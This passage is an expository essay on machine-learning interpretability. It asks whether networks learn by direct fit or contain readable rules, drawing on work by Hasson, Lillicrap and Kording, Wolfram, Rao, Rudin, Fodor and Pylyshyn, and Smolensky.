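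Dense coverage is harder to achieve than the sine experiment suggests. On a line from −5 to 5, 10,000 points are about 0.001 apart. The same spacing would take 100 million points in a square of that width and a trillion in a cube. In the 128 dimensions of FaceNet's output, covering every combination of just two values per dimension would take $2^{128}$ examples, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The training set can be dense only if real faces vary in far fewer than 128 independent ways.

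### Glass boxes and rules as by-products

Hasson and colleagues support their account with five parallels between evolution and learning:

| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| Organisms produce many varied offspring | A learner meets many varied examples |
| Genes preserve adaptations across generations | Adjustable connections preserve what an individual learns |
| The genetic code can express very different organisms | A large network can express very different solutions |
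| Natural selection removes harmful variations | The objective function strengthens useful behaviour |
| The process repeats over generations | The process repeats over examples |

The first parallel is looser than the others, because ordinary training varies the examples while it revises a single network.

Critics often call neural networks black boxes, meaning that they produce correct answers without an explanation of how. Hasson and colleagues reply that networks are "fully transparent 'glass boxes'", since engineers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the objective function, and can inspect every weight. They argue that people find networks opaque only because they expect readable rules inside. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording had made a related argument in 2019. Hasson and colleagues compare understanding a network through how it was built and trained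 to evolutionary theory, which explains how organisms came about but can't predict which ones will exist in a million years.

They accept that readable structure can appear. A researcher who examined the sine network could find something resembling a sine wave inside the training range, and they note that language models may pick up some grammar from text. But they argue that if an ordinary network seems to have learned a rule, the rule is probably a property of the training data more than of the network. In their account, the rule is a by-product of fitting, and the network "does not 'use' the rules to extrapolate". They think a researcher who believes the network works by following the rule is repeating the mistake of biologists before Darwin who saw purposes in nature.

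Hasson and colleagues limit the argument to part of human thought. They think direct fit explains much of what psychologists call System 1, the fast and automatic processes such as recognising a face. But people also use System 2, which is slow and deliberate reasoning. People look for explicit rules, extrapolate to new kinds of situation and invent mathematics, and Hasson and colleagues do not explain how these abilities arise from direct fit. In 2020 these abilities seemed to the researchers to be out of reach for direct-fit models. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so either direct fit can do more than the researchers expected or those systems also do something else.

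### Whether the sine failure comes from learning or from the units

The fixed function inside each unit is called its activation function. Hasson and colleagues do not name the one they used, but Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved how networks with the usual activation functions behave far from the data. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With a single input, the output of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments with a finite number of bends, so past the last bend it is a straight line. Another common function, tanh, levels off, and networks built from it approach a constant. Neither kind of network can repeat a wave forever, whatever its weights.

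However, that proof does not fully explain the failure between 5 and 15. When Hasson and colleagues retrained their network on the random walk, it fit a much more irregular curve over the whole range, so it almost certainly had the capacity to fit a sine wave there too. The first training set had no examples beyond 5, so nothing in it steered gradient descent toward weights that would do this.

Ziyin and colleagues tried a different activation function, which they call Snake:

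$$x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax).$$

The Snake function rises like a straight line with a regular ripple, whose frequency depends on $a$. A network of Snake units learned a sine wave and continued it beyond the training range with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height. In *FAN*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) built networks in which half the outputs of each hidden layer are sines and cosines by default. These networks also continued periodic curves, which an ordinary network and a transformer failed to do.

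So networks don't always fail this way. But in both designs, people built in the repetition, and learning the period can still be difficult. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that Snake networks consistently failed at periodic extrapolation, whether or not training could adjust $a$. In their simplest test, a single Snake unit had to imitate another with $a = 1$, starting from a value of $a$ between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs found the right value. The error has many dips as $a$ changes, and gradient descent usually stopped in one near its starting point.

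The best results in Belcak and Wattenhofer's comparison came from populations of networks that started with different guesses at the period. In two of the three methods, the most successful networks then reproduced with new guesses. This is close to blind variation and selection, and it worked better than following the gradient because the gradient is misleading when the guessed period is slightly wrong. But each network received the position's remainder after division by its guessed period, so these networks also had repetition built in.

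Changing how the input is encoded can also let a network continue a periodic function beyond its training data. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) used a network of five 512-unit layers with no periodic units. They scaled all positions to lie between 0 and 1, wrote them as binary digits, and trained on those below 0.7. The network continued sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves from 0.7 to 1 when the waves had 24 cycles over the whole range, but it did much worse with 17 cycles. The method cannot go past the end of the chosen range. When given each position as a single number, the same network could not fit even the training data.

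Powell and colleagues do not propose a mechanism, but they point out that each digit must take both values during training, so the positions beyond 0.7 are new combinations of familiar digits. Whether a case lies outside what a network has learned depends partly on how the input represents it.

*The Extrapolation Problem*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar figure. It argues that a person would recognise the pattern instantly, and that no amount of data will make today's kind of network extrapolate. One commenter replied that people can continue the wave because they already know about sine waves, and another replied that networks can acquire such expectations from earlier training. Both objections are good, because the essay compares a person who has seen repeating patterns for years with a network that has seen one stretch of one curve.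 The sine experiment shows that a general-purpose network with no preference for repetition will not continue a wave, but it leaves open whether trained networks can contain rules that extrapolate.

### What "interpolation" means in many dimensions

It is obvious which points on a line lie between −5 and 5, but "between" needs a definition for photographs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a standard one based on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new case inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation.

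By this definition, interpolation almost never happens in high dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For 128 dimensions, that is about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ examples, or 700 million times the size of FaceNet's training set. Real faces are not spread evenly through a ball, so this is only a rough guide.

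Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They examined the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, produces for each picture just before assigning a label. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, about 1%. They conclude that current networks are almost always extrapolating, including those that outperform people. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalisation in many dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense, even when the new cases come from the same source as the training set.

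If interpolation requires new inputs to lie within the convex hull of the training data, then Hasson and colleagues are wrong that FaceNet succeeds by interpolation. But this would not show that FaceNet has learned rules. Balestriero and colleagues see their result as a reason to doubt that the hull definition is very informative about generalisation, and they call for a better one.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022), a direct reply, argues that the earlier work measured the hull in the wrong space. A curve through many dimensions is itself one-dimensional, and a point halfway along it lies between its ends even though the point is not on the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and photographs, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in their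 last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all the test pictures fell inside the hull. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

With 16 compressed dimensions, about half the test pictures fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them with those outside. A picture's distance from the nearest training example predicted success better than whether it was inside the hull, and accuracy fell as that distance grew. Direct fit would predict this result, which also explains how 200 million photographs might cover the range of human faces densely enough. The experiments used small networks and simple classification tasks, so they are weaker evidence about language models.

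The most defensible version of direct fit therefore defines interpolation as answering cases that lie close to training examples in the space the network has learned. Interpolation in this sense does not exclude an internal rule. In van Rossem and Saxe's trained network, the inner states had merged into an "even" group and an "odd" group, so copying the answer of the nearest state works in the odd-ones task, although copying the answer of the most similar string fails. The final step, which looks like interpolation, works only because a two-state rule has already sorted the strings.

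The same ambiguity affects research on whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways, as people do when they understand a sentence they have never heard. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes networks that process structure and content separately, so that a new combination becomes two familiar problems. It notes that one could therefore argue that such networks never go beyond their training distribution. The steps of the odd-ones procedure are familiar in the same way, since two states and two possible bits give only four cases, all of which appear in short strings. Following a rule often means applying familiar steps in a new order. To decide whether a network does this, researchers have to study how it maps the raw input to the space where similar cases have similar answers.

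### From a process without rules to a product without rules

Hasson and colleagues write that direct fit removes the need for interpretable rules "to guide learning". This claim is about how a network learns, and the evidence for it is strong. They then add that engineers should not impose human interpretations on the network's solution, which is a claim about what it has learned. Their comparison with evolution does not justify moving from the first claim to the second, and their own table of parallels includes a counterexample, the genetic code. Cells read genetic messages three letters at a time, and a table of 64 entries gives the amino acid that each triplet adds to a protein. Nobody designed this procedure, but cells follow it and students can learn to apply it.

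The by-product claim is about both where a rule comes from and whether the network uses it. Hasson and colleagues are probably right that most rules in a trained network reflect regularities in its data. But a rule can come from the data and still produce the behaviour, as it did when the odd-ones network handled strings far longer than any in its training set. The claim that networks do not use such rules to extrapolate is therefore not true of all networks, though it may be true of many. Researchers can test each case by changing the inner states that seem to carry the rule.

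The rule also cannot be a property of the data alone, because van Rossem and Saxe's network did not form it when the initial weights were too large. This result is also a problem for the glass-box argument, because the network that formed the rule had the same architecture, learning rule and objective as the one that did not. Someone who knew only those three components could not tell which network was which. Someone with access to every weight could find out, but only by doing the kind of analysis that the glass-box argument treats as unnecessary.

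Biologists explain the heart in two compatible ways. Evolutionary theory explains how hearts came to exist, and physiology explains how they pump blood. A doctor who knew only how hearts evolved could not treat a faulty valve. Similarly, a network's architecture, learning rule and objective explain how it came to perform well, but a person who wants to know why it gave a particular wrong answer needs something closer to physiology, an account of how the network works internally.

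Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) replied from within neuroscience in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*. They describe the view as treating structured theories of the mind as "just so stories", and object that it offers "only the scantiest roadmap" for research. They ask how neuroscientists can form and test new hypotheses about mechanisms if useful computation simply emerges from unconstrained optimisation. In a later article, Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) recommend studying brains under more natural conditions, arguing that models built from tightly controlled experiments often explain little outside them. That advice concerns which data to collect, but doesn't answer the question about mechanisms.

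Saxe and colleagues propose studying simplified networks whose learning can be worked out exactly. One kind leaves out the activation function, so each layer only multiplies and adds. For some starting weights, mathematicians can calculate how every connection will change during training. The results explain why such networks learn broad distinctions, such as animal or plant, before finer ones, such as rose or daisy, and why they pass through temporary errors like those of young children, who may think that worms have bones. This approach explains a network by its architecture, learning rule and objective, as Hasson and colleagues recommend, but it also yields specific predictions about what the network will represent and when. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge the worry that these results may not carry over to large, realistic networks.

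Fitting the data and finding the rules may also be the same process. The LessWrong essay *deep learning as program synthesis* treats learning from observations as an attempt to reconstruct the program that generated them, with a preference for simpler programs. If that hypothesis is right, a learner with no knowledge of the rules could still end up with an approximation of them, provided that the rules are simple enough to be the easiest way to fit the data. The odd-ones task meets that condition, but face recognition may not, because differences between faces result from many small facts about growth, ageing and lighting. For such tasks, direct fit remains a plausible explanation of why researchers find no short rule. Its weakness is that it also predicts they will find none for tasks where a short rule exists and training can find it.

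## The view that learned solutions are too complex for a short account

Someone can reject direct fit and still expect to find nothing readable in a trained network. On this view, the network contains real structure that produces its answers, but any accurate account of that structure would be about as complicated as the network. Some defenders attribute this complexity to the world that networks learn from, and others to the way training searches for solutions. A few have tried to prove mathematically that no short account can be right.

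### Short code and a complicated world

A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. The trained network has millions of weights, which anyone can inspect but nobody can use to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this difference arises because people wrote the code, while most of the information in the weights came from training examples, which reflect the world's many details.

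Lillicrap and Kording give the example of what adults know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and the ones in a famous song are red. No principle would let anyone work out these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording also cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

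Lillicrap and Kording use two games to show how much tasks can differ. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, which has about $10^{1600}$ games even counting only reasonably likely ones, with 800 moves and 100 options at each. They suggest that the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who had learned the few most useful rules would still lack a huge number of minor ones that together matter a great deal.

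Attempts to shrink trained networks also support this view. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions were no easier to understand. They also doubt that brains have a simple middle-level description like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

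Go is a weaker example for this view because a network that plays it well can have a short description. In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play against itself, without human games. Its weights came from short code, the rules of Go, random numbers and a lot of computation. In principle, anyone who reran the code with the same random numbers would get the same network. That description doesn't help explain the network's moves, but it shows that they must be hard to explain for some reason other than the complexity of the world. The argument fits object recognition much better, because there the training examples supply most of the information.

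Lillicrap and Kording think researchers may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they do not claim to have proved that such networks are beyond understanding. They propose a demanding test for this language. Programmers should be able to use it to write a strong Go or image network without training one.

### Solutions that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram argues that the complexity of learned solutions comes from the search that finds them. He replaced neural networks with systems simple enough to draw in full. One was a cellular automaton with three colours, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the rule is a table with $3^3 = 27$ entries. Wolfram wanted a rule that would make a pattern grow from a single cell, last exactly 40 steps and vanish.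 His program changed one random entry at a time and rejected changes that took the lifetime further from 40. It found many such rules, and none seemed to use the kind of clear procedure an engineer would build.

Wolfram also searched for "rule arrays", in which each cell is black or white and follows either rule 4 or rule 146 at each step. The search decides which rule applies where, and the aim was a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays black and its neighbours stay white, so the pattern would last forever. Under rule 146, a lone black cell turns white. An engineer could therefore use rule 4 everywhere except at one point, where rule 146 turns the cell white at the right moment. Wolfram notes that random mutation normally misses this easy solution. Most of his runs ended with a complicated pattern that happened to last 50 steps. He compares the process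 to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks that fit.

Wolfram explains these results by computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if no shortcut gives its result faster than carrying out the steps. Adding the numbers from 1 to $n$ is reducible, because the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the sum without adding them one by one. Wolfram thinks that even very simple programs often behave irreducibly, and that this produces so much variety that random changes can usually find something that works. He concludes that to make a learning system understandable, engineers would have to keep it reducible, which would deny it much of the power of computation. He allows that every irreducible system has some "pockets of computational reducibility", but he is unsure whether the ones in neural networks will reveal anything about how the networks process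 information.

A system can be irreducible even when its rule is short. The automaton's 27-entry table takes about 43 bits to store, and a person could work through all 40 steps by hand. The automaton therefore has an internal rule that people can use to predict the result, but they can't see why the pattern dies at step 40 rather than step 39 without running the steps. AlphaGo Zero may be hard to explain for a similar reason, since people can't tell from its short training code which moves it will learn to play.

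Wolfram's experiments show that a search can pass over a simple solution and settle on an obscure one, but it is less clear that trained networks do the same. His search rewarded only lifetime, so a solution that reached a given lifetime by coincidence scored as well as one that reached it through a clear mechanism. A network that has to answer thousands of varied examples correctly is much less likely to succeed by coincidence. When Wolfram trained rule arrays on examples of a function, using inputs with a single black cell, they learned it. But when he tried all possible inputs, including those with several black cells, the most common result was a meaningless all-white row.

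The search method also mattered. In a similar task with a target of 30 steps, Wolfram had the program test every possible single change and make the best one. Starting from a uniform array, it found a solution that he describes as very "mechanical". This method doesn't always work, and it got stuck when he tried to teach an array a function. Still, the result suggests that some of the obscurity came from random mutation rather than the task. Wolfram expects the evolved computations to be irreducible but does not prove it.

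### What a much shorter explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for a limit that would hold for any system and any search method. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, since a program can include a translator between languages. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers can prove theorems about it but can rarely measure it.

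Write $K(f)$ for the complexity of the model and $K(g)$ for that of a proposed explanation, which Rao treats as a simpler function that imitates the model. His complexity gap theorem is that if

$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant, then $g(x) \neq f(x)$ for at least one input $x$. The proof takes only a few lines. If the two functions agreed on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $K(f)$ would not be the length of the shortest program after all.

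The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it guarantees only one error. Suppose a network correctly reports whether a 20-bit string has an odd number of ones, except on 100 scattered strings. An exact account has to list the exceptions, which could add 2,000 bits to a rule that fits on one line. An account that leaves them out is far shorter and is wrong on about 0.01% of strings. Whether those errors matter depends on whether the exceptions are harmless glitches or, for example, passwords that unlock hidden behaviour.

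The theorem also doesn't show that any particular network is complex. $K(f)$ measures the complexity of the function the network computes, not the number of its weights. A network with a billion weights that had learned the odd-ones rule perfectly would have a tiny $K(f)$, and Rao points out that a simple function has an equally simple exact explanation.

Rao derives a much larger error for random functions, which assign yes or no to each possible input by coin toss. His argument establishes that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims the same for explanations nearly as long as the table, which cannot be right, because a copy of the table with a few rows missing would get almost everything right. The result doesn't apply to tasks that a network can learn from examples, since no network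 could generalise on a random function.

He also points out that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover cases near a given input. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then throughout a ball of radius $r$ around that input, it stays within $Lr$ of its value at the center. When $Lr$ is small, a single number describes the output accurately enough. Such an explanation may be faithful, but a user learns little more from it than that very similar cases get similar answers.

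Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness to the model. For an input $x$ and a correct output $y$, their inequality is roughly

$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + \ell \;\ge\; C(y \mid x).$$

Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, and $\ell$ is the length of an exact explanation of how the model responds to $x$. $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Anyone with an exact explanation could reconstruct the model's probabilities, and would then need only about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to pick out $y$. If both terms on the left were small, this would give a program for $y$ shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

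This limit is weak. A program can always print $y$ directly, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much greater than the length of $y$. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than the answer it explains, and for a network that answers yes or no, the required length is almost zero. A real explanation may have to be far longer, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A short program could find a perfect Go move by checking every possible continuation, though it would never finish in practice. The inequality therefore places almost no limit on explanations of perfect play. Suzuki and Wang leave time limits to future work. Their advice that regulators should expect incomplete explanations of AI may well be sensible, but it rests more on the present state of the field than on the inequality.

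### Whether the failure of expert systems settles the matter

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a stronger conclusion from the history of AI. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, would be a set of readable rules describing its behaviour on every input, and that any such set is equivalent to an expert system. Because expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set can exist and that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no rules can capture.

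In the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. The resulting programs worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. Cheng sees this as confirming the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". He also retells the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a master butcher. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng argues that no number of separate rules can express such continuous relationships.

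Cheng uses "expert system" in two senses. He equates expert systems with any set of rules that people could read, but his historical evidence covers only the rules that engineers managed to write down after interviewing specialists. The failure of those programs shows that experts cannot put everything they know into words. This does not limit the rules that researchers might extract from a trained network, since nobody would have to know those rules beforehand. Van Rossem and Saxe, for example, found their network's two-state rule by mapping its inner states.

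The claim about continuous relationships is also too strong. The planets all pull on one another continuously, yet Newton's law of gravitation takes one line to state. A language model running on a computer already has a complete description in discrete rules, namely its weights and the arithmetic that combines them. Rules can therefore express what the model does, and the obstacle is that people can't understand the model by reading them.

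Even if no set of readable rules could cover everything a language model does, such rules might still explain some of its valuable abilities. An engineer who can't explain one component of an engine may still understand how the rest produces power. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of networks have scientific and safety value, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the valuable part is exactly the part that can't be explained.

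### Long accounts that people can read

Most of these arguments conclude that people could not understand a learned solution because no short account of it exists. An encyclopaedia is a counterexample. No formula generates its articles and nobody memorises them all, but a reader who wants to know about balloons can look up one entry and understand it without reading the others. Likewise, Lillicrap and Kording's own facts about balloons cannot be compressed, but each one is easy to understand.

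Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it were regular. They reply that their theorem already covers this case, because a regular text always has a short equivalent, such as a one-line program that prints "01" a million times. Their reply does not address long texts like an encyclopaedia, which is readable because it has separate entries in familiar words, not because it repeats itself.

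They have a stronger case when they deny that a list of weights is an explanation. At 238 words a minute, day and night, a person could read about 4 billion bits a year. Reading a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years. The main problem, though, is that no single weight means anything by itself. At the same speed, someone could read the 100,000 numbers of a compressed ImageNet network, at 16 bits each, in about three and a half hours and still have no idea how it recognises a dog.

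Readability therefore depends less on total length than on whether people can understand a network's parts separately, and on how many of those parts affect each answer. If an answer about balloons depended on a dozen readable parts, a reader could ignore the millions of others, but no reader could add up 100,000 slight influences, even after understanding each one. Go may be like the second case, which would preserve the point of Lillicrap and Kording's example even though AlphaGo Zero has a short description. Engineers may have some control over how well the parts separate, for instance by training language models in which most weights are zero.

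### Laws that hold across networks

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) respond to the broader pessimism about understanding neural networks. They argue that a mathematical theory of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is already taking shape. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to resemble physics, with laws about overall quantities instead of a record of every weight.

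One such law concerns the curvature of the error, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights change. With a single weight $w$ and an error of $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$, the curvature is $a$, and each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$. The weight settles only if $a$ is less than $2/\eta$. Otherwise, each step overshoots by at least as much as the last. When researchers trained real networks with gradient descent on the full training set, the largest curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed near it. Researchers have also worked out how to adjust the training settings for networks of different widths, so engineers can choose a step size on a small network and keep it for a much larger one.

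Simon and colleagues also collect evidence that different networks often arrive at similar results. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal states become more similar to those of image models. These findings are hard to reconcile with Wolfram's view that each training run produces its own unrelated solution. However, the amount of similarity depends on how researchers measure it, and two networks could be similar without either being interpretable.

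Much of Lillicrap and Kording's argument would still hold if learning mechanics succeeded. Simon and colleagues do not want a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world. They say people invented deep learning because it is hard to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values. They leave the work of explaining what a network's inner parts do to the field of mechanistic interpretability. They hope that field will be the biology of deep learning and their own theory the physics.

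### When a simple model does as well

People can sometimes avoid the problem by using a simple model, but the statistician Leo Breiman thought this usually made predictions less accurate. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) urged his colleagues to make more use of algorithms that predict well without assuming how the data arose. He accepted that such algorithms were harder to understand, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

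The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off always exists. She is mainly concerned with tables of data whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of past offences. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

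- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. People did not write these rules. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{fraction of wrong answers} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

so it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.005$, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for its rule lists on data from Florida, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The results varied by nearly two percentage points between test sets, so the two were effectively equal.

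This comparison is of limited relevance to neural networks because experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner did not keep it secret. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) offers a better test. On a wide range of problems about reoffending, several opaque learning methods were equally accurate, while standard methods for building readable models did worse. The researchers suggested that equally accurate readable models might exist but be hard to find. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reviews later work on the same subject and finds that simple models can do as well as black boxes.

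*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) similarly concludes that a black box does not seem necessary for good performance on a data set from the credit-scoring company FICO, though it leaves open whether the same is true elsewhere in finance. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

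Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains these results with what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, his observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large, Rudin argues, it probably includes some simple ones. She also thinks Breiman's B grade for decision trees was unfair, because it reflected CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree by rules of thumb and never checks whether a better one exists. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. CART's failure to find a good tree did not show that none existed, just as the failure of expert systems does not show that no readable rules would work. In Wolfram's work on rule arrays, the search likewise kept missing a solution that needed only one well-placed cell.

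Rudin's argument depends on the data being noisy. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events the data doesn't record, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a simple one can come close to the best. Labeled photographs have little of this noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complicated model can keep improving until it is almost always right. Rudin acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate work on images and language, and she does not expect the Rashomon effect to be as strong there.

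Images and language also don't come as tables of meaningful variables. A reader can understand a rule about a person's age but not one about the brightness of a single pixel, because the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. A readable account of an image network would first need larger units, such as edges, ears or faces. Rudin thought in 2018 that engineers could build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but her tabular data on offenders and borrowers cannot show whether an ordinary image network forms such units without being designed to.

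## The view that capable systems must contain structure

There are several arguments that any sufficiently capable network must develop internal structure, even if nobody designs it to. On these arguments, a system's abilities show that it must contain representations whose parts can be recombined, or a model of its surroundings. If one of these arguments held for a wide range of tasks, direct fit could not fully explain how networks perform them, however many examples the networks had seen.

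### Abilities that come in families

The best-known argument from language is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which appeared when neural networks were becoming popular as models of the mind. They pointed out that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They used the term systematicity for this link between the ability to understand one sentence and the ability to understand related ones. Someone who learned a language from a phrase book could lack it, because each entry is separate. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

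Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by the parts that sentences share. If two sentences consist of the same words in the same kinds of position, anyone who can build one can build the other. They apply the same reasoning to thoughts and conclude that thoughts must also have parts that can change places. They expected animals to show systematicity too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

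The representations in networks of the time seemed to have no parts that could be rearranged. If one unit stands for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", nothing in the design guarantees that a network with the first unit will also have the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could build a network whose representations have such parts, but they would have regarded it as hardware for a symbolic mind, much as a computer's circuits are hardware for its programs.

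In Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, a machine of the kind they favour must have explicit symbols but not explicit rules, though people often remember the argument as requiring both. The machine's whole program can be wired in, and they even thought that some rules had to be implicit, for a reason much like Ryle's regress. The chain of exclusive-ors would meet their requirement, since its bits are explicit.

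The weak point in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is its demand that the architecture guarantee systematicity. A design may allow a network that understands only one of the two sentences, while training makes that outcome very unlikely. Van Rossem and Saxe's design, for example, permitted a lookup table, but with suitable settings training produced the two-state rule. Training could likewise produce systematicity that the design permits but doesn't guarantee. The argument gives good reason to expect parts that can be rearranged in any system that is systematic. It doesn't show that every capable network is systematic, or that a network systematic in some of its abilities must be systematic in all of them.

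### Parts that share the same units

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) shows how a network can have movable parts without reserving separate units for each one. Smolensky's work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method represents each word (the filler) and each position in the sentence (the role) by a list of numbers. To put a word in a position, it multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the position's list, which gives a table called a tensor product. It then adds up the tables for all the words.

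Suppose the list for John is (1, 2) and the list for the girl is (3, 5). Let the role of the one who loves be (1, 1) and the role of the one who is loved be (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\7&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Half the sum of the two columns is (1, 2), which represents John, so he is the one who loves. Subtracting the second column from the first and halving the result gives (3, 5), which represents the girl, so she is the one who is loved. "The girl loves John" gives a table with columns (4, 7) and (2, 3), and the same calculations identify the girl as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. Every number in either table depends on both people, so inspecting the units one at a time would not reveal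 either person.

Defenders of symbols objected that John's numbers cannot cause anything because they are not physically present in the finished table. This objection seems too strong, because who loves whom does affect the output if later parts of the network carry out the two column calculations. Experiments can test whether the later parts do this.

Smolensky also rejected the idea that a network with this structure is merely hardware for a symbol system. He thought a network that only imitated symbolic programs would be as brittle as they were. In his view, symbols often describe the information in a network well, but the network processes that information by satisfying many soft constraints at once, which discrete rules can only approximate. If he is right, people could understand what a network represents without having a short, exact rule for what it does next.

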